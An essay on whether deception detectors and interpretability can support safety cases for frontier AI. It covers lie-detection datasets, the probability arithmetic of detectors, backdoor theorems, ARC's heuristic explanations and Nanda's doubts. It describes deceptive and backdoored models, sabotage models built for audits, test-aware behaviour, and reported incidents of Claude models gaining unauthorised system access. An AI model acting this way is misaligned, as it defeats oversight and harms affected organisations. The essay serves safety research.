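One widely used test tells the model that it is a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. In another case, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this identity so firmly that they think the prompt had changed its beliefs. If they are right, a detector that classified its answer as honest would be correct but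 would be scored as a miss under the usual label.

Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in existing data. In one dataset that others had used to test detectors, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers. Wrong labels can make a detector seem better or worse than it is.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced the problem by training mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as the result of a calculation. Based on another AI model's judgments, they estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong. This approach narrows the target, and the probes are not meant to catch a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements.

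Cooney and colleagues checked what their models believed by reading the models' reasoning, and removed examples in which the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. This favoured detectors that also read the reasoning, and the one they tested did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They describe the difficulty as circular, because researchers need a way to detect a lie before they can prove that a model is lying. Lies that no existing method can expose are never labelled, so they never count as misses. The study also did not train any model to evade the detectors.

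## What a safety case gains from a detector that has only been proved to exist

A safety case is a reasoned argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough, together with the evidence for it. A company may have to present one before it opens a nuclear plant or puts a new aircraft into service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI models also present safety cases.

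In a safety case, a developer could cite a proof that a deception detector exists. How much the proof would help depends on what the rest of the argument requires.

### What the argument has to establish

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their example, the scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep below one in ten million per year the chance that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is the reasoning for why the model meets the objective, and the evidence is test results, expert reports and forecasts.

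Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The argument must also be about outcomes, so it isn't enough for a developer to show that it tested the model with the best available methods, because those methods may be poor. The claim that an efficient deception detector exists for models of this kind isn't enough either, because it is true whether the developer's model is honest or deceptive.

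Safety engineers call an unanswered reason for doubt a "defeater". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats an argument with defeaters as incomplete. Its example is a safety case about cyberattacks that considers only financial harm.

A developer can use capability tests to argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. A deceptive model could undermine either argument, so developers want a detector.

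### What developers have asked of interpretability

In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic published sketches of three safety cases for models capable of sabotage, and wrote that none of them fully succeeds. In the one that relies on interpretability, the developer looks for "features of high concern", patterns in the model's activations that correspond to things like an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these patterns appear more than a handful of times while the model is in use, the developer withdraws it and returns to a weaker one.

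Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find these features. The usual method, dictionary learning, generally finds only patterns that occur on some of the inputs it analyses, and an intent to cause harm should almost never occur in ordinary use. Researchers could look for it in transcripts of harmful behaviour from other sources, or in models deliberately made to misbehave, but they would have to hope that the same pattern appears when a model misbehaves on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thinks they could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but not enough to be highly confident. A reply from the sketch's side calls finding the features an open problem that isn't obviously solvable. The sketch therefore describes how a developer should use a detector, but not how to get one.

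Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that interpretability "currently seems very far from achieving the level of confidence required" to carry much weight in a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly says that developers need much better techniques to make alignment arguments.

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial version of a full argument about a deployed model. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible. They called it a risk report because it described the existing risk and did not claim to meet a target set in advance. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took six months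 and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman found that the standard plan of arguing separately from capability, alignment and control was inadequate for the models of the time.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying a model in isolation. It relied on several kinds of evidence, including the model's measured abilities, its training and its similarity to earlier models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and lists interpretability as one of several inputs to the assessment. Anthropic expected backdoors that affect only narrow situations to be especially hard to catch, and assumed that the model might misbehave in rare ways that nobody had found.

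By October 2026, Anthropic had reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, included evidence from interpretability. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the reason was a series of cybersecurity incidents, so the company changed its estimate because of something its models had done rather than a reading of their internals.

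### Why a theorem leaves the probability at 5%

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is deceptive. The developer has a detector that examines a whole model, with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 models like this one, 500 would be deceptive and 9,500 honest. The detector would pass 25 of the deceptive models and 9,405 of the honest ones. If it passes the developer's model, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to 25 in 9,430, or about 0.3%.

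If the detector's recall were only 50%, it would pass 250 deceptive models, and a clean result would lower the probability of deception to about 2.6%. An alarm would be strong evidence with either detector, raising the probability to 83% for the better one and 72% for the worse.

Now suppose the developer has only a proof that a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate exists. If someone ran such a detector, it would have a 94.3% chance of passing the model, which would lower the developer's estimate to 0.27%, and a 5.7% chance of raising an alarm, which would increase the estimate to 83.3%. Weighted by these probabilities, the two estimates average exactly 5%, the developer's starting estimate. The developer can't count the clean result in advance just because it is more likely, so the estimate stays at 5% until somebody runs the detector.

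A proof might change the 5% indirectly. For example, a lemma in it might show that deceptive models need an unusual structure that training rarely produces. That lemma would lower the estimate whether or not a detector existed.

The calculation also depends on knowing the recall, which is hard to measure when researchers have few deceptive models to test. Anthropic built three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotaged the company's work, and a person working with an automated auditor identified all three without flagging two harmless models. This result is encouraging, but a method with only 37% recall would still catch all three about one time in twenty. With that recall and a 1% false alarm rate, a clean result would lower a 5% probability that a model is deceptive only to about 3.2%. The three models also had not been trained to hide what they did. In another exercise, the automated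 auditor working alone found the problem in seven of ten models.

A strong safety case has to meet a much stricter standard than these results can support. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a company might have to keep its lifetime chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 0.25%. Even the 95% detector leaves a 0.27% chance that this one model is deceptive, though not every deceptive model would cause a catastrophe.

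### What an existence proof does add

A theorem can still affect what developers and researchers do, most clearly by refuting the claim that no efficient test is possible. That claim is a serious defeater for any plan to detect deception, and it is correct for backdoors in polynomial-size circuits under standard cryptographic assumptions. A proof that an efficient detector exists for some realistic class of models would remove the defeater for that class, but the safety case would still have no test result.

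The proof could also justify spending more on the search. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a detector exists, and a 20% chance that a five-year project would find it if it does. The project has a 10% chance of success, and a proof of existence would double that to 20%. This is probably the best practical argument for working on existence first. But the proof does not change the chance of finding a detector that exists, which depends on how hard it is to find. The search took 13 years for the Kadison–Singer partition and has gone on for more than twenty for knotless embedding, while developers release new models every few months.

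To prove anything about detectors, researchers have to define the models, the inputs and the permitted errors. Other researchers can then recognise a detector when they find one. Work on distinguishing mechanisms has lacked such a definition, which may be why it has stalled. But a definition that makes a theorem possible can leave out the dangerous case. The backdoor game, for instance, assumes a random trigger, which a deceptive model wouldn't have.

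A careful proof also shows which assumptions the result depends on. The theorem that fast defenders can't detect backdoors covers attackers who can write the model directly. Kaneko's more hopeful result covers attackers who can only add training data, which suggests that a developer should strictly control who can edit a model's weights. This kind of lesson is useful when people can control whether the assumption holds. A developer can restrict access to its servers, but it can't ensure that a deceptive model's trigger is random.

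### Keeping records for a detector that doesn't exist yet

A detector may be found later, which is a good reason to keep whatever it would need. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Researchers who have the weights and a transcript can rerun the transcript and recover the model's activations almost exactly, so a probe invented in 2030 could examine a conversation from 2026. Some detectors would need more than this. For example, to build one of ARC's explanations afterwards, researchers would have to repeat the training, using the same random seed and the training data in their original order.

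Stored records have already proved useful. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which it found by scanning about 141,000 stored transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August a fourth incident was found in them. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the evidence was already in storage when Anthropic published its February report on that model's risks. Keeping the transcripts made the discovery possible, but someone still had to search them, and the incident went undiscovered for seven months.

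Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. It has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. Such a check would make an archive more trustworthy, since a detector built later is of little use if someone has altered the transcripts or a different model produced them.

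An archive can't prevent harm that occurs before researchers find the detector. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being deceptive, a deceptive model has a 20% chance each year of doing serious harm, and researchers find the detector three years after release. The chance of serious harm before then is about 2.4%, the same as if no detector existed. The developer can avoid this risk by waiting for the detector before releasing the model, but the theorem puts no limit on how long the wait will be.

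Anthropic has published an essay on a strategy that accepts some of this risk, called "putting up bumpers" after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. The developer builds many largely independent safeguards, including interpretability audits and monitoring after release, to notice a misaligned model early and correct course. The strategy depends on detectors that work now, even if they are imperfect, because a detector that might arrive in three years can't help catch a model that is misbehaving today.

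### Approaches that require the proof in hand

Some researchers want developers to produce a safety certificate that others can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a general version of this approach. The developer supplies a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A program called a verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. An auditor can check this proof, but could not check a certificate that had only been proved to exist.

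The certificate is only as reliable as the world model. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, if the world model left out the possibility of feeding the cameras a fake picture, there could be a valid proof that the diamond is safe even though a robber could still steal it. Writing an adequate world model for a system that talks to millions of people is an enormous task, and nobody has done it.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others attempted something narrower in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, then used their understanding of its internals to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes two easy extremes. Checking every input gives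 the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long, since there are already about 17 million possible lists of four numbers between 1 and 64. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short but worthless. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length.

This is a demanding test of interpretability, because a wrong account of how the network works won't produce a valid proof with a good bound. ARC supported the research, but considers proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Suppose 10,000 such interactions each push an output up or down by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But unless someone can prove that they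 don't all push the same way, the proof has to allow for a total of 100.

It is also hard to prove that a network contains no hidden pattern, just as it is for the digits of π. In an image-recognition network, researchers may find that one unit detects curves because it receives signals from an earlier curve detector. To prove this, they would have to rule out any other unit that cancels those signals. In practice, they assume there is no such unit unless somebody finds one.

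ARC wants to make this kind of assumption systematic. Its "heuristic explanations" treat the parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, which then changes the estimate. For the small transformer, this method gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

ARC measures how good such an explanation is by counting the bits of surprise that remain. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". There are 256 possible inputs, and without an explanation each "true" is as surprising as a coin landing heads, for a total of 256 bits. One explanation is that the last gate is an "or", which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. Another explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always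 true. This takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but usually it won't be. A safety case that used a heuristic estimate would therefore also need to claim that people had searched thoroughly enough for hidden structure. People trust SHA-256 for a similar reason, and in both cases a new discovery can overturn the claim. A proven bound doesn't have this weakness, but for a large network it would probably be too loose to be useful.

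### Nanda's argument and the replies to it

Some people see interpretability as the most reliable way to find deception, because they think a deceptive model must leave traces inside itself. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, replied that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour are likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had previously believed that interpretability could provide such safeguards.

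He accepts that it would probably be harder for a model to fake its internal processing than its answers, but he questions whether people could read that processing well enough. Current tools miss things and make errors, and nobody knows the true contents of a network, so progress is hard to measure. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules alongside their cleaner structure. Above all, researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether it is absent or they have missed it. A proof that a detector exists would not answer any of these objections, because they concern finding the detector and knowing that it works.

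Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, each likely to miss different things. In the probability example, suppose two detectors each have 50% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. If their errors are independent, clean results from both lower the probability from 5% to about 1.3%. If they always make the same errors, it falls only to 2.6%, the same as with one detector.

A safe model and a dangerous one could give identical results on every behavioural test that people run. Only a detector that examines the models' internals could then tell them apart. This is a good reason to keep working on interpretability, but it doesn't show that anyone will find such a detector.

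Another reader suggested a way to avoid having to prove that nothing is missing. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception might be. Nanda replied that current reconstructions of a model's activity can carry information nobody has noticed, and that many individually sensible parts might combine into something unexpected. He mainly doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%. A third reader said that existing explanations covered at most about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they were meant to explain.

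When asked about the high accuracy of Apollo's deception probe, Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar kinds of input in new generations of models. Later results mostly support him, since the probes' performance still varies greatly with the kind of deception and the setting.

A more optimistic reply was that developers may not need to find all deception. On this view, a nearly aligned model will either help people make its successors more aligned or secretly preserve its own goals, so developers would only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That is easier to measure, but a detector that misses more deception in each new model would show a fall even if deception was increasing.

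By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to understand models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's turn to problems where researchers can measure whether a method helps. One example is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Simple changes to the model's activations reduced this recognition better than more complex methods did. Anthropic used the same kind of change when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, running most of its important behavioural tests both with and without the change.
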